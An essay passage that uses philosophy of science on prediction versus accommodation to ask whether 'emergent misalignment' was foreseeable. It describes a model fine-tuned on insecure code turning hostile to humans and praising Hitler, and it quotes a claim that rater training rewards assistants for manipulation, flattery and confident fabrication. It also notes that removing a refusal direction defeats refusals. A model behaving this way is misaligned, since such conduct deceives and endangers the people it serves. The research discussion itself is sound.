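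Steele and Werndl admit that it is unclear how to construct such probabilities, and that philosophers disagree deeply about what they mean. Yet how much a result supports a theory can depend heavily on them. Suppose that, before an experiment, a theory had a 10% probability of being true and gave the result a probability of 80%. If the result had a probability of only 20% assuming the theory was false, the experiment would raise the theory's probability to 31%. If the result had a probability of 60% on that assumption, the theory's probability would rise only to 13%. So we have to know how surprising the result would have been without the theory, and that is hard to judge for someone who has known the result for a year.

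It is also hard to know how much else to subtract. To imagine a world without the insecure-code experiment, we have to remove the follow-up experiments, and perhaps also some of the explanations it prompted. A theory that nobody would have formulated without the result has no obvious earlier probability. The detective has a version of this difficulty, because she never mentions the people she would have suspected if the evidence had been different. Steele and Werndl reply that this mainly affects how confident we should be in a theory overall. To compare two stated theories, we need the probability that each gives to the result, and can ignore theories that nobody stated.

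The best substitute for imagining that we don't know about emergent misalignment is to look at what people wrote before February 2025, though those writings contain no figures for the likelihoods.

### Why most philosophers reject strong predictivism

Even if accommodated results give a theory some support, predicted results might give it more. Strong predictivism is the view that predicted results give more support simply because they were predicted. On this view, if two scientists hold the same theory and have the same evidence, but only one of them built the theory to fit that evidence, the evidence supports the theory less for her than for her colleague.

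Dellsén thinks the best objection to strong predictivism is that it gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came into existence. Philosophers have several accounts of what justifies a belief, such as its basis in perception or its coherence with other beliefs, but none of them includes how someone constructed it. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds it hard to believe that we should now have less confidence in general relativity if physicists had discovered the bending of starlight before 1915 and Einstein had used it to construct the theory. Syrjänen also reports the objection that we should normally use all the evidence we have, but strong predictivism would reward a theorist for not looking at some of it.

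Jarrett Leplin tried to explain why it matters whether a theory was built to fit a result. If it was, he argued, we can explain the fit by how the theorist built the theory. If she predicted the result, we can explain the fit only by supposing that the theory is correct. Dellsén answers that these explanations do not compete, because a theorist can adjust her theory to fit a result and still end up with a correct theory.

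The intuition behind predictivism is nevertheless strong. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it and then publicly "predicts" what she has already found. She is plainly cheating, yet if prediction and accommodation supported a theory equally well, her lie would make no difference to how well supported her theory is.

Weak predictivists can explain why her lie matters without claiming that timing matters in itself. They take a prediction to be a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method, so she has faked the sign. A sign is less useful the more we know about what it indicates, so an observer who could inspect her method and every alternative directly might not need to know when she saw the data. Roger White, who calls his own view strong, argues that even a fully informed scientist would need to know this, because we can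 never be completely sure how reliable our ways of choosing theories are. Dellsén still classes him with the weak predictivists, which suggests that the line between the two views is not very sharp.

### Tuned climate models

Climate scientists routinely face this problem. Their models contain quantities that nobody can measure well, and they often choose the values that best reproduce past temperatures, a practice called tuning or calibration. A common example is the aerosol forcing, which is how much small particles from industry and other human activity alter the Earth's radiation balance. The particles probably cool the planet overall, but their effect on clouds is very uncertain.

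Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model must not also count as evidence for it. Randall and Wood wrote in 2007 that if scientists tune a model to match an observation, the match cannot build confidence in the model. Others have warned of circular reasoning. Steele and Werndl argue that this ban on "double-counting" is mistaken, at least by Bayesian standards.

Steele and Werndl start by treating a model with an unknown quantity as a family of specific models, one for each possible value. Tuning compares these models by how probable each makes the data. Data that favour one value over another therefore support one specific model over another, so tuning is a kind of testing. It is more controversial whether the same data can also support one whole family over another. To answer this, Steele and Werndl average the probability that each family's models give to the data, weighting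 each model by how plausible its value was before seeing the data.

The invented example below has two theories that each leave one setting open. For any given setting, both theories make the data equally probable.

| Setting | Probability of the data | Plausibility beforehand in theory A | Plausibility beforehand in theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
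| High | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.248 | 0.039 |

Given the data, the medium setting is the most probable one in both theories, and both fit equally well when tuned to it. The data still favour theory A by about six to one, because theory B fits well only with a setting that its supporters had reason to think unlikely. A persona account has a similar setting, which is how much more likely a malicious character is than a careless one to slip a security hole into someone's program. If the value that fits emergent misalignment would have seemed far-fetched in January 2025, the fit supports the account only a little. The fit supports it more if the value would have seemed natural then, even if nobody wrote it down until later.

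Steele and Werndl find this kind of reasoning in climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared models that include both natural and human influences on the climate with models that include only human ones. They let the aerosol forcing vary between 0 and −3 watts per square metre and compared each version with the past temperature record. The best-fitting versions all included natural influences and had an aerosol forcing between 0 and −1.5. The same record therefore halved the range of the forcing and favoured the models that include natural influences.

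Researchers can also tune two sets of models to the same data without getting evidence that favours either. Reto Knutti and colleagues published one set of models in 2002 and another in 2003, and tuning each to past temperatures gave the same range of aerosol forcing. Both sets also fitted the data equally well, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. Steele and Werndl add that the data would have counted against one set if it had needed a much stronger and less plausible forcing than the other.

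John Worrall has resisted the step from specific models to families. He argues that data used to work out the details of a theory within an accepted framework support those details but not the framework itself. If some data seem both to fix the details and to support the framework, he thinks that part of the data fixed the details and the rest supported the framework. Steele and Werndl reply that dividing the data this way discards information, since all of the data bear on both the details and the framework. They seem to be right within the Bayesian approach, but their calculation requires a plausibility for each setting that does not already reflect the data, which is the problem of old evidence again.

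They are more cautious about confidence in a model as such. To know how far the data support a model against every alternative, we have to estimate how probable the data would be if the truth were something nobody has thought of. Some climate scientists think this is impossible for long-range forecasts, because the future climate may behave in ways that past data do not reveal. Withholding some data from tuning would not help with this problem.

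People also disagree about how much tuning takes place. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2016) disputed an article's claim that nearly every model is calibrated precisely to twentieth-century climate records. In one large set of simulations, the temperature trend for that century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, which they considered far too wide a range for precise tuning. They defended a German group that had tuned its model to avoid an implausible climate sensitivity of 7 °C, but thought that tuning to a particular value within the accepted range would be unjustified. How much an accommodated result should count depends partly on such details, because a model tuned to avoid one implausible value could still have failed to match the record.

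In his talk *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued against both the ban and Steele and Werndl's view that tuning is just ordinary hypothesis testing. He accepts that data used to tune a model can support it, but thinks that successful predictions support it more in some cases, including climate models. His reason, given in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014), is that a model may have good features that are "epistemically opaque", or difficult to detect except through its predictive success. For example, a climate model might match past temperatures because it represents clouds well or because two of its errors cancel out. Its makers may be unable to tell which by inspecting it, but a model with cancelling errors will probably do worse on data they didn't use to tune it.

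In a later article, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl called both the special status of unused data and the ban on double-counting "too crude". Their disagreement with Frisch is smaller than it looks, because their calculation works if someone can state how plausible each version of a model was and how well each fits the data, while Frisch is concerned with models too complicated for anyone to do this reliably. For those models, a successful prediction can provide information that the calculation leaves out.

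## Why might prediction be the mark of a better theory?

Weak predictivists disagree about what merit a successful prediction indicates. The theorist may have a reliable way of finding true theories, or the theory may be simpler or more unified than one forced to fit the data.

### A hundred coin flips

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagined two people who each state the results of 100 coin flips. A woman watches the first 99 flips, reports what she saw, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. A man writes down all 100 results before the first flip, including heads for the 100th, and his first 99 turn out to be correct. Both give the same random-looking sequence. But when Maher asked people how probable heads was on the last flip, they said about 1/2 in the woman's case and nearly 1 in the man's.

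The arithmetic supports them. The chance of guessing 99 fair flips correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Suppose we start out thinking that there is one chance in a billion that someone can reliably foresee coin flips. A reliable forecaster would get all 99 right, so by Bayes' rule:

odds that the man is reliable = 10⁻⁹ / (1/2)⁹⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ to 1

We should therefore be practically certain that the 100th flip will be heads. The woman would have read back the 99 results correctly whether or not she could predict flips, so the chance that she is reliable stays at one in a billion. Maher proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, a successful prediction makes it more probable that the method behind a theory is reliable, which in turn makes the theory more probable.

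A short run of successes is much weaker evidence. Each correct call only doubles the odds, so if we start from one chance in a million, ten correct calls raise the odds to about one in a thousand, twenty make them about even, and thirty make them about a thousand to one. One successful prediction in science can raise the odds more than a single correct call does, but only if it was much less likely to succeed by luck than a guess about a coin flip.

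Maher's historical example is the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged 62 elements by atomic weight, found gaps in the pattern and described in detail three elements that he thought would fill them. Other chemists were sceptical. After they discovered gallium and scandium, which matched two of his descriptions, they came to expect the third element, germanium, which they found in 1886. Maher thinks the increase from 62 elements to 64 is far too small to explain this change of attitude. Chemists had doubted that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method. When John Newlands presented an earlier scheme in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Maher's view is that the discoveries of gallium and scandium convinced chemists that the method was good.

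It is uncertain whether this happened. Douglas and Magnus conclude from the historical debate that nobody knows how much of chemists' acceptance of the table came from the new elements and how much from its success with familiar chemical facts. Howson, who had analysed the coin example with Allan Franklin, denied that their analysis applies to Mendeleev.

Maher himself points out that the argument also fails under some conditions. If we already know that a method is perfect or worthless, we learn nothing about it from its successes. The argument also fails if the choice between prediction and accommodation is itself a clue to the outcome. Suppose an experimenter flips the coin 100 times in secret and asks for predictions only if the last flip was tails. Anyone who then predicts heads for the last flip will be wrong, even if their first 99 predictions were right.

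A more common problem is that many people may be guessing. If 1,024 people each call ten coin flips, we should expect one of them to get all ten right by luck, and she will seem able to predict flips to anyone who doesn't hear about the others. No realistic number of guessers could explain 99 correct calls, however. Syrjänen makes a similar objection to the idea that successful predictions show a theory to be true. Scientists compete and try many theories over a long period, so he considers predictive success an unreliable guide to truth.

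Marc Lange changed the example in a different way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In his version, the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people say the 100th will continue the pattern. It hardly matters which of them saw the 99 flips before answering, since we would expect both to be right.

Lange explains this with the idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which evidence for one claim doesn't support the others. "Copper conducts electricity and Lisbon is in Portugal" is an example. A random-looking list of flips seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, so 99 correct items give us no reason to trust the 100th. But the man's success suggests that the items are connected in a way we haven't noticed. In the alternating sequence, we can see the connection ourselves.

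Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Before any flips, we might have given one chance in a billion to the hypothesis that the coin always alternates. The 99 alternating flips favour that hypothesis over a fair coin by a factor of 2⁹⁹, even if nobody thought of it until afterwards. But there are 2⁹⁹ possible sequences of 99 flips, and we had no reason in advance to single out the random-looking one, so a hypothesis that specifies it starts with a probability small enough to cancel out the gain.

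Lange thinks that theorists who accommodate data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. When experiments with light failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, Hendrik Lorentz added to his theory of electrodynamics the hypothesis that moving objects contract. According to Lange, evidence for either one did not support the other, and Einstein rejected the combination essentially for that reason. Even if Lange is right about Lorentz, he has described only a tendency. An evaluator who can see how the parts of a theory support one another does not need to know the order in which the theorist put them together.

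### Fudged theories and overfitted curves

Scientists want simple theories that also cover a wide variety of evidence. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, based what he called the fudging argument on the tension between these aims. A theorist who knows about an awkward result may complicate her theory to capture it, perhaps without noticing. If she doesn't know the result, she has no motive to add the complication and would not know which one to add. Lipton compares her to a doctor in a double-blind drug trial, whose judgements are more reliable because he does not know which patients received the drug.

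The phlogiston theory provides an example of fudging. It held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston, but experiments showed that some substances gain weight when they burn. Some of its defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the measurements, but it conflicted with the background belief that substances don't have negative weight, and with the fact that many things get lighter when they burn.

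The example also suggests an objection: negative weight is a strange idea whenever somebody proposes it, so we could judge the theory itself and ignore the order of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipton answered that scientists are imperfect judges of how coherent a theory is. A scientist may think her own addition is natural when her colleagues can see that it isn't. This is a good answer for complicated or loosely stated theories, where a fudge is easy to miss, but it is less convincing for a theory that fits on a page.

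Lipton also gave an argument that he considered more straightforward. Scientists can choose which predictions to test, and since they want to make a strong case, they tend to choose precise tests and new kinds of evidence. They have no such choice about data that already exist. He accepted that this shows only that predictions tend to be better evidence as a group. It gives no reason to think that a particular result would have counted for more if someone had predicted it.

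Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made a more exact argument about fitting curves to data. Measurements contain errors, so even a correct theory will almost never fit the data perfectly. If a theorist makes her curve fit more closely than a good theory should, she is partly fitting the errors. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it leads to poor predictions.

Suppose that a gardener measures a seedling once a week for five weeks and gets 3, 3, 5, 9 and 10 cm. His measurements have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 cm. He could suppose that the height is constant, that it rises in a straight line, or that it follows a more complicated curve through all five points. To compare such models, Hitchcock and Sober use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

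score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so each parameter lowers the score by one point. Akaike showed that the score is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data. The table gives the results for the seedling, with each log-probability measured relative to a perfect fit.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Log-probability | Score | Forecast for week 6 |
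|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant height | 1 | −22 | −23 | 6 cm |
| Straight line | 2 | −2 | −4 | 12 cm |
| Curve through every point | 5 | 0 | −5 | −2 cm |

The straight line misses four of the five measurements by 1 cm and still has the best score. The complicated curve fits all five perfectly, but it implies that the seedling will have a negative height the following week. Their scores differ by only one point because five measurements are too few to distinguish the models clearly. But if the gardener had fitted the complicated curve and then waited a week, the next measurement would have made its failure obvious.

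Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Penny's successful prediction makes no further difference if they propose the same theory, or if both state their theories and we can calculate the scores. But if we don't know what they proposed or how they arrived at it, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

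This is hard to apply outside curve-fitting. Douglas and Magnus point out that Hitchcock and Sober's examples all concern the step from measurements to a pattern in the world, such as a plant's rate of growth. Explaining the pattern is a further step. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that the open commitments of a broad theory work like adjustable parameters, but it is often unclear how to count them. For example, an assumption about which fictional villains would write insecure code might count as one parameter or twenty.

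### Searching until something fits

Mayo thinks that predictions impress us because they are often severe tests. A test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. Her example of the class average showed that a hypothesis built from the data can still pass a severe test. But she objects to building hypotheses by searching through many possible connections and reporting the ones that look strong.

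Her example is a study in which researchers compared many infant-training experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school, and found a number of high correlations. Suppose there were 20 experiences and 20 traits, making 400 pairs, and each pair had a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical threshold by luck. About 20 pairs would then pass even if no experience had any effect on any trait. A researcher who named one pair in advance would have only a 5% chance of being misled about it, while one who looked through all 400 would almost certainly find at least one that passed.

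Hitchcock and Sober noticed that Mayo applies her definition of severity differently in the two cases. For the class average, she asks whether that particular hypothesis would fit the scores if it were false. For the infant study, she asks whether the search would have turned up an impressive correlation even if none were real. Mayo replied that both versions express the same conception of severity.

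An explanation may fit a surprising result closely and still be one of fifty that somebody could have offered for fifty different results. To judge how severe the test was, we need to know about the other forty-nine, but we often can't, because people rarely write down explanations for results they didn't get.

A prediction is not always a severe test. *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* (Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado, 2023) gives the example of someone who predicts that at least one red car will pass during several hours on a busy road. The prediction is almost certain to succeed, so its success is not evidence that she understands traffic. Prediction also doesn't rule out selection, since a researcher can test several predictions and mention only the ones that succeeded.

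### The archer and the endorser

Lipton tells a story about his two sons to illustrate a popular argument for prediction. The older boy shoots an arrow at a target on the side of a barn and hits the bull's-eye. The younger boy shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow. We give the older boy more credit for archery, and it seems that we should also give a theory more credit for predicting a result than for being made to fit one afterward.

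Lipton rejects the argument because it confuses the theory with the theorist. If the data had been different, the theory would have been wrong, whether the scientist had predicted the actual data or accommodated them. Accommodation would have protected only the scientist, who would have proposed another theory and avoided embarrassment.

White accepts the distinction but thinks that facts about the theorist are relevant. Whether a theory implies a result is a matter of logic and needs no explanation, but we can explain why the theorist selected a theory that implies it. She may have designed the theory to do so, or her way of selecting theories may be reliably aimed at the truth, like a good archer's shot. Her success is evidence of good aim if she did not design the theory to fit the result, but not if she did, because then she would have succeeded even with poor aim.

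White's argument shows that a prediction can reveal a good archer. It doesn't follow that an accommodation is the sign of a bad one, because the boy who painted the target might be the better shot. If a scientist has a long record of successful predictions, her after-the-fact explanation of a new result may deserve more confidence than a correct prediction from somebody with no record.

Eric Barnes, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks we should ask on what grounds people endorsed a theory, rather than how anyone constructed it. Suppose one scientist builds a theory around a known result, and a second scientist, who has never heard of the result, endorses the theory for other reasons. When the second scientist learns of the result, it counts as a successful prediction for her, even though the first scientist accommodated it.

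Barnes defines an endorsement as a public statement of how probable the theory is. The stated probability must be at least as high as the evaluator's own, and high enough that success would add to the endorser's credibility. Prediction therefore comes in degrees. Someone who gives a theory a 95% probability predicts its consequences more strongly than someone who gives it 60%.

On Barnes's account, someone who endorses a theory can support it in two ways. First, if she is credible, her endorsement suggests that her background beliefs include good reasons for the theory, even if we don't know what they are. Second, if the theory's prediction then succeeds, the success makes those reasons more likely to be true, and they in turn support the theory. Barnes argues that the discovery of Mendeleev's three missing elements supported his scientific and methodological beliefs in this way, while the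 elements he had already arranged could not. Barnes also suggests that we distrust accommodation partly because scientists may feel social pressure to endorse a theory and claim more confidence in it than their evidence justifies.

All this assumes that the evaluator treats other people's opinions as evidence. If the endorser has written out her reasons, a competent evaluator can assess them directly and learns less from knowing that someone found them convincing. The method also depends on public records. As Strittmatter and colleagues note, a person who explains a result afterwards may have expected it all along without saying so. A missing prediction is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had grounds to make one.

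### What follows from the core

Worrall thinks the merit lies in the logical relation between the theory and the result. As in the dispute over tuned models, he holds that a result used to set a free parameter (something the theory's core leaves open) typically doesn't support the core. The result supports the specific version of the theory with that parameter set only if we have independent reasons to believe the core, which Worrall calls conditional confirmation.

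His example is the yellow light from a sodium lamp. The core of the wave theory leaves the wavelength of each colour open. To find the wavelength of sodium light, a physicist can shine it through two narrow slits and measure the pattern of light and dark bands on a screen. According to the theory:

wavelength = spacing of the bands × distance between the slits / distance to the screen

If the slits are 0.5 mm apart and the screen is 1 m away, a spacing of 1.18 mm gives a wavelength of 590 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). If the spacing had been 1.4 mm, the physicist would have accepted a wavelength of 700 nanometres just as readily. Assuming light is a wave, the measured spacing is good evidence that its wavelength is 590 nanometres, but it is not evidence for that assumption.

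Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, the theory implies where the dark bands will fall when the same light passes through a single slit. For a slit 0.1 mm wide and a screen 1 m away, the first dark band should be 5.9 mm from the centre. She can no longer change the wavelength to suit this result, so if the band is there, it supports both the specific version of the theory and its core.

Some results support the core without any such measurement. Augustin Fresnel's version of the wave theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc has a bright spot at its centre, and an experiment confirmed it. The centre is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so waves that pass the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another, whatever their wavelength. Nobody had to observe the spot to set a parameter. The spot was a surprise, but Worrall insists that this made no difference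 to its value as evidence. He cares whether anyone needed the result to construct the theory, regardless of whether someone happened to use it.

On this view, even very old observations can provide strong support. Astronomers had known since antiquity that the planets sometimes appear to reverse direction against the stars. If the earth and the planets orbit the sun, the reversals follow, because we watch the planets from an earth that regularly passes them or is passed by them. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to place each planet on a small extra circle, called an epicycle, and adjust the circle to match the observed reversals. The reversals therefore supported the core of Copernicus's theory but gave Ptolemy's theory only conditional confirmation.

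Howson used prior probabilities to reach a similar conclusion. Suppose that two frameworks each have a probability of 20%. One implies a particular result. The other has a free parameter with ten equally plausible values, only one of which fits the result. The version with that value starts with a probability of 2%, so after the result the first framework is ten times as probable as that version, although both fit the result equally well. The calculation is the same whether the frameworks or the result came first.

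In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argued that Maher had found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's view was a less well formulated version of his own. This seems too quick in the case of the coin flips. The man who called 99 of them correctly offers no theory whose core we could examine. We have only his record, which is impressive because he made his calls before the flips.

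Worrall's account also depends on what he calls natural auxiliaries. Even the bright spot does not follow just from the idea that light is a wave, since the derivation also assumes a round disc and a suitably small light source. Those assumptions are harmless because an experimenter can check them without looking at the spot. But if supporters of a theory can call any helpful assumption natural, they can claim that any result follows from the theory's core. An evaluator can guard against this by asking whether people accepted the assumption before the result, or at least had other reasons to accept it.

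### When accommodation is better

Dellsén sees an advantage in accommodation because scientists can distort data as well as theories. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data agree with her prediction, while one who already has the data can honestly get a good fit by changing the theory.

Dellsén's examples include the physicist René Blondlot, who claimed in 1903 to have found a new kind of radiation, called N-rays. N-rays do not exist, but more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing their effects, and Dellsén thinks at least some of them were sincere. He also discusses Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance implied that one generation of his plants should have three yellow peas for every green one. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that somebody, possibly an assistant, had falsified the data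 from most of Mendel's experiments. Dellsén remarks that Fisher would have had no reason for suspicion if Mendel had collected the data before he thought of the laws. In surveys, 2% of scientists admit they have fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% say they know of colleagues who have.

To work out the effect on a theory, Dellsén uses an extension of Bayes' rule for uncertain data:

new probability of the theory = (probability if the data are accurate × chance that they are accurate) + (probability if they are inaccurate × chance that they are inaccurate)

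Suppose the theory has a probability of 60% if the data are accurate and 20% if they aren't. If the data were accommodated and we are 98% sure of them, the theory's probability is 59%. If the same data were predicted and we are therefore only 90% sure of them, it is 56%. With these invented numbers, accommodation has a small advantage.

Accommodation's advantage is smaller still if we have other reasons to trust the data. Dellsén accepts that it practically disappears for a scientist who gathered the data herself, and that it may also disappear when others can easily check them. For example, several teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, so there is little reason to suspect that somebody invented the result to suit a theory. In most cases, Dellsén expects prediction and accommodation each to have some advantage, and he sees no obvious way to tell which is larger, so he doesn't claim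 that accommodation is better overall.

Syrjänen argues that most of the supposed advantages of prediction do not hold up. He agrees that overfitting, fudging and searching for correlations are real problems for accommodation, but argues that prediction has problems too. Once these are counted, he thinks the difference either disappears or follows from more basic principles of good evidence. He considers any remaining advantage modest, and thinks a theorist can often outdo it by accommodating more data. In a 2023 article he went slightly further, judging the two roughly equal, with accommodation sometimes better. He prefers to judge a theory by the range and specificity of its implications, which do not depend on the theory's history.

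This seems right about theories that are clear enough to inspect, but it is less helpful when the evaluator has to rely on somebody who could have adapted a story to the evidence. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, analyse a murder case of this kind, based on a real one in California. A police officer sees a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer. The man says he only witnessed the murder and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. An expert then reports that unidentified DNA from the scene is of a type much more common among Samoans than in most other populations.

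The DNA report confirms a risky claim if the defendant described the killer before he knew about it, but if he had already heard about it, he could have invented a killer to match. Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty man who knew about the report would certainly blame a Samoan, while one who did not know would have only a 5% chance of doing so. An innocent man who really saw a Samoan would say so either way. The defendant's statement therefore favours that innocent explanation over guilt by 20 to 1 if he did not know about the report, and not at all if he did.

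The dates matter here only because they help show what the defendant knew. If the expert had written the report first but kept it in a locked drawer, the defendant's story would be just as impressive. Mortera and Thompson agree with Syrjänen that one has to examine the connection between theory and evidence case by case, but here that connection includes what the defendant knew.

### What do other people think?

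Lipton sometimes asked his audiences to vote on the question. Most people had an opinion, and most of those who voted thought predictions provide more support. A large minority thought it makes no difference.

Strittmatter and colleagues tested the question in an experiment with 101 people recruited online. Participants read about a patient who sees two doctors. One doctor diagnoses a disease from the symptoms and correctly predicts which three of twenty routine tests will come back positive. The other doctor sees the same test results before diagnosing a different disease. Both diseases are fictitious. Participants rated the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100, and explained their answers.

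On average, they rated the predicted diagnosis as more probable, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.068 and another gave 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. They also rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, with a p-value of 0.003 on both tests. The difference was therefore clearer for the doctor than for the diagnosis. This is roughly what Maher and White would expect, because they treat a prediction primarily as evidence about the person or method.

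The written explanations were more divided. On how probable the diagnoses were, 29 people favoured the doctor who predicted, 13 favoured the one who saw the results first, and 59 had no preference. Twenty-five of the 29 gave the doctor credit for predicting, for instance by inferring that he had more expertise. Some of the 13 suspected the doctor who predicted of looking only for confirmation, although the story made clear that the tests were routine and that he had no control over them.

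The experiment doesn't fully address the philosophical question because the doctors proposed different diseases, so participants never compared a predicted and an accommodated version of the same theory. Participants also judged both doctors together, and the researchers suspect that the successful prediction made the shared test results look more impressive for the other doctor too, which would have reduced the difference in how the two were judged. Even without these problems, the study is about how people reason, and the majority could be wrong.

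### What should an evaluator look for?

An evaluator who wants to know how much a result supports a theory can look for the following:

- From Maher's argument: how unlikely the success would have been by luck, and how many other people made predictions that failed.
- From Lange's: whether evidence for one part of the theory also supports the other parts.
- From Lipton's: complications in the theory that serve only to capture a result its author already knew.
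- From Hitchcock and Sober's: how many things the theorist could adjust, compared with the amount of data.
- From Mayo's: how many explanations or correlations people searched through, and how often such a search would find a good fit if none of them were true.
- From White's: the theorist's record on results that she did not design her theories to fit.
- From Barnes's: who endorsed the theory without relying on the result, how confidently they did so, and for what reasons.
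- From Worrall's: whether the result follows from the core with assumptions that people had other reasons to accept, or only after someone used it to set a free parameter.
- From Dellsén's: whether the people who collected the data had a stake in the theory, and whether anyone else has repeated the work.
- From Syrjänen's: whether the predictions have faults of their own, and whether a rival theory accommodates much more evidence.

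## Did anyone predict emergent misalignment, or is it only obvious in hindsight?

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment in print before February 2025. Some people had published ideas they might have derived it from. Once the result was out, others said they had expected something like it. To judge such claims, we need to know what people thought beforehand, and psychologists have found that people's memories of this are unreliable.

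### The survey before the release

Evans's team had prepared for the objection that their result was obvious. Before releasing the paper, they surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Evans described the survey in a social media thread, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Respondents judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the team's real results with other plausible ones. Evans said that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

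A critic called the result straightforward, arguing that the team had deliberately trained the model to undermine people. Evans responded by bringing up the survey, and the critic replied that in this case he disagreed with the researchers who had answered it.

Evans mentioned the survey again in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, calling it "a little survey" and repeating that people had not expected the result. Asked whether anyone had predicted the effect on theoretical grounds, he said he didn't think so and knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument for this kind of generalisation. He gave no figures on either occasion, and the team does not appear to have published the number of respondents, their ratings or the list.

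Later in the same interview, Evans explained the effect much as the persona accounts do, though he added that nobody has a full explanation. So he finds the persona explanation plausible but doesn't think anyone proposed it in advance.

In the supplement to their Nature article, Betley and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour. They had a reason to stress the surprise, because they were defending the word "emergent", which in machine learning describes abilities that appear in larger models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. They could also have missed an earlier prediction, since much of what other people had written was in forum posts.

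### Who said they saw it coming?

Some of the people best placed to foresee the result did not claim to have predicted it. Janus, whose essay set out the simulator account, thought very few people would have expected it, and asked those who called it unsurprising why they had never talked about it before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, said he wouldn't have predicted it. He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are tangled up with one another.

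A pseudonymous poster called Teortaxes said that the result made sense in retrospect, but that they would by default have expected the training to make the model less capable in general and to give it a hacker's habits within programming, such as offering to break into something when asked to analyse code. The post is useful because it shows what a well-informed person might have expected instead.

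Colin Fraser, another commentator, said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would have unpredictable effects on others. Mowshowitz gave him a little credit for this. The prediction was correct, but it didn't specify what the effects would be, so many other unexpected changes would have fit it equally well.

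Roon, also pseudonymous, was the poster whose view was closest to the persona accounts. Roon did not find emergent misalignment surprising in itself, reasoning that a chatbot's persona comes from its later training combined with the characters available in pre-training. That is close to the core idea of the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published a year later. But roon was surprised at how far the model generalised from bad code alone. It was reasonable to have both reactions, because the core idea does not determine how far any set of examples will move the character.

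The referees for Nature also disagreed about how surprising the result was. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the step from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising", since the two have little in common on the surface. Another referee, in a first report, describes the observation as original and the effect as an unexpected generalisation, though of questionable significance. In the second report, the same referee objects that the effect "isn't surprising", because of work that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024.

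Arditi's team had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. Removing that direction made it hard for the model to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The referee reasoned that a narrow dataset could therefore teach a model to stop refusing in general.

The change between the two reports looks like hindsight, especially as several teams had published follow-up work in the meantime. However, the first report had already suggested investigating the refusal direction, so the referee may only have changed the emphasis. A more serious problem with the argument is that the insecure-code model still tended to refuse, as the comparison with the jailbroken model showed. Betley's team made this point in reply, and added that Arditi had since written about emergent misalignment without mentioning the refusal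 work. Mowshowitz thought Arditi's paper was the only one with a plausible claim to have anticipated the result, but he concluded that nothing in it implies that a model trained on malicious code will start praising Hitler.

### Was it obvious a year earlier?

The most detailed claim of foresight comes from Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment and thinks researchers underuse the simulator account. In 2026 he argued that anyone applying the account could have predicted emergent misalignment more than a year in advance. As evidence, he quoted a passage from his January 2024 essay *Goodbye, Shoggoth*.

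The essay compares a base model to a magic stage that summons animatronic dolls, which represent the characters. The quoted passage is about training a chat model on human ratings, as in RLHF. Dearnaley points out that the base model has already learned every manipulative trick known to humanity. He says a few percent of the people it learned from were psychopaths, and it also learned from fictional villains. Whenever the assistant happens to try one of these tricks on a rater and succeeds, training is likely to reward it, so the assistant will use the trick more often. He concludes that this is why chat models are so often long-winded and flattering, and sound confident about things they have made up.

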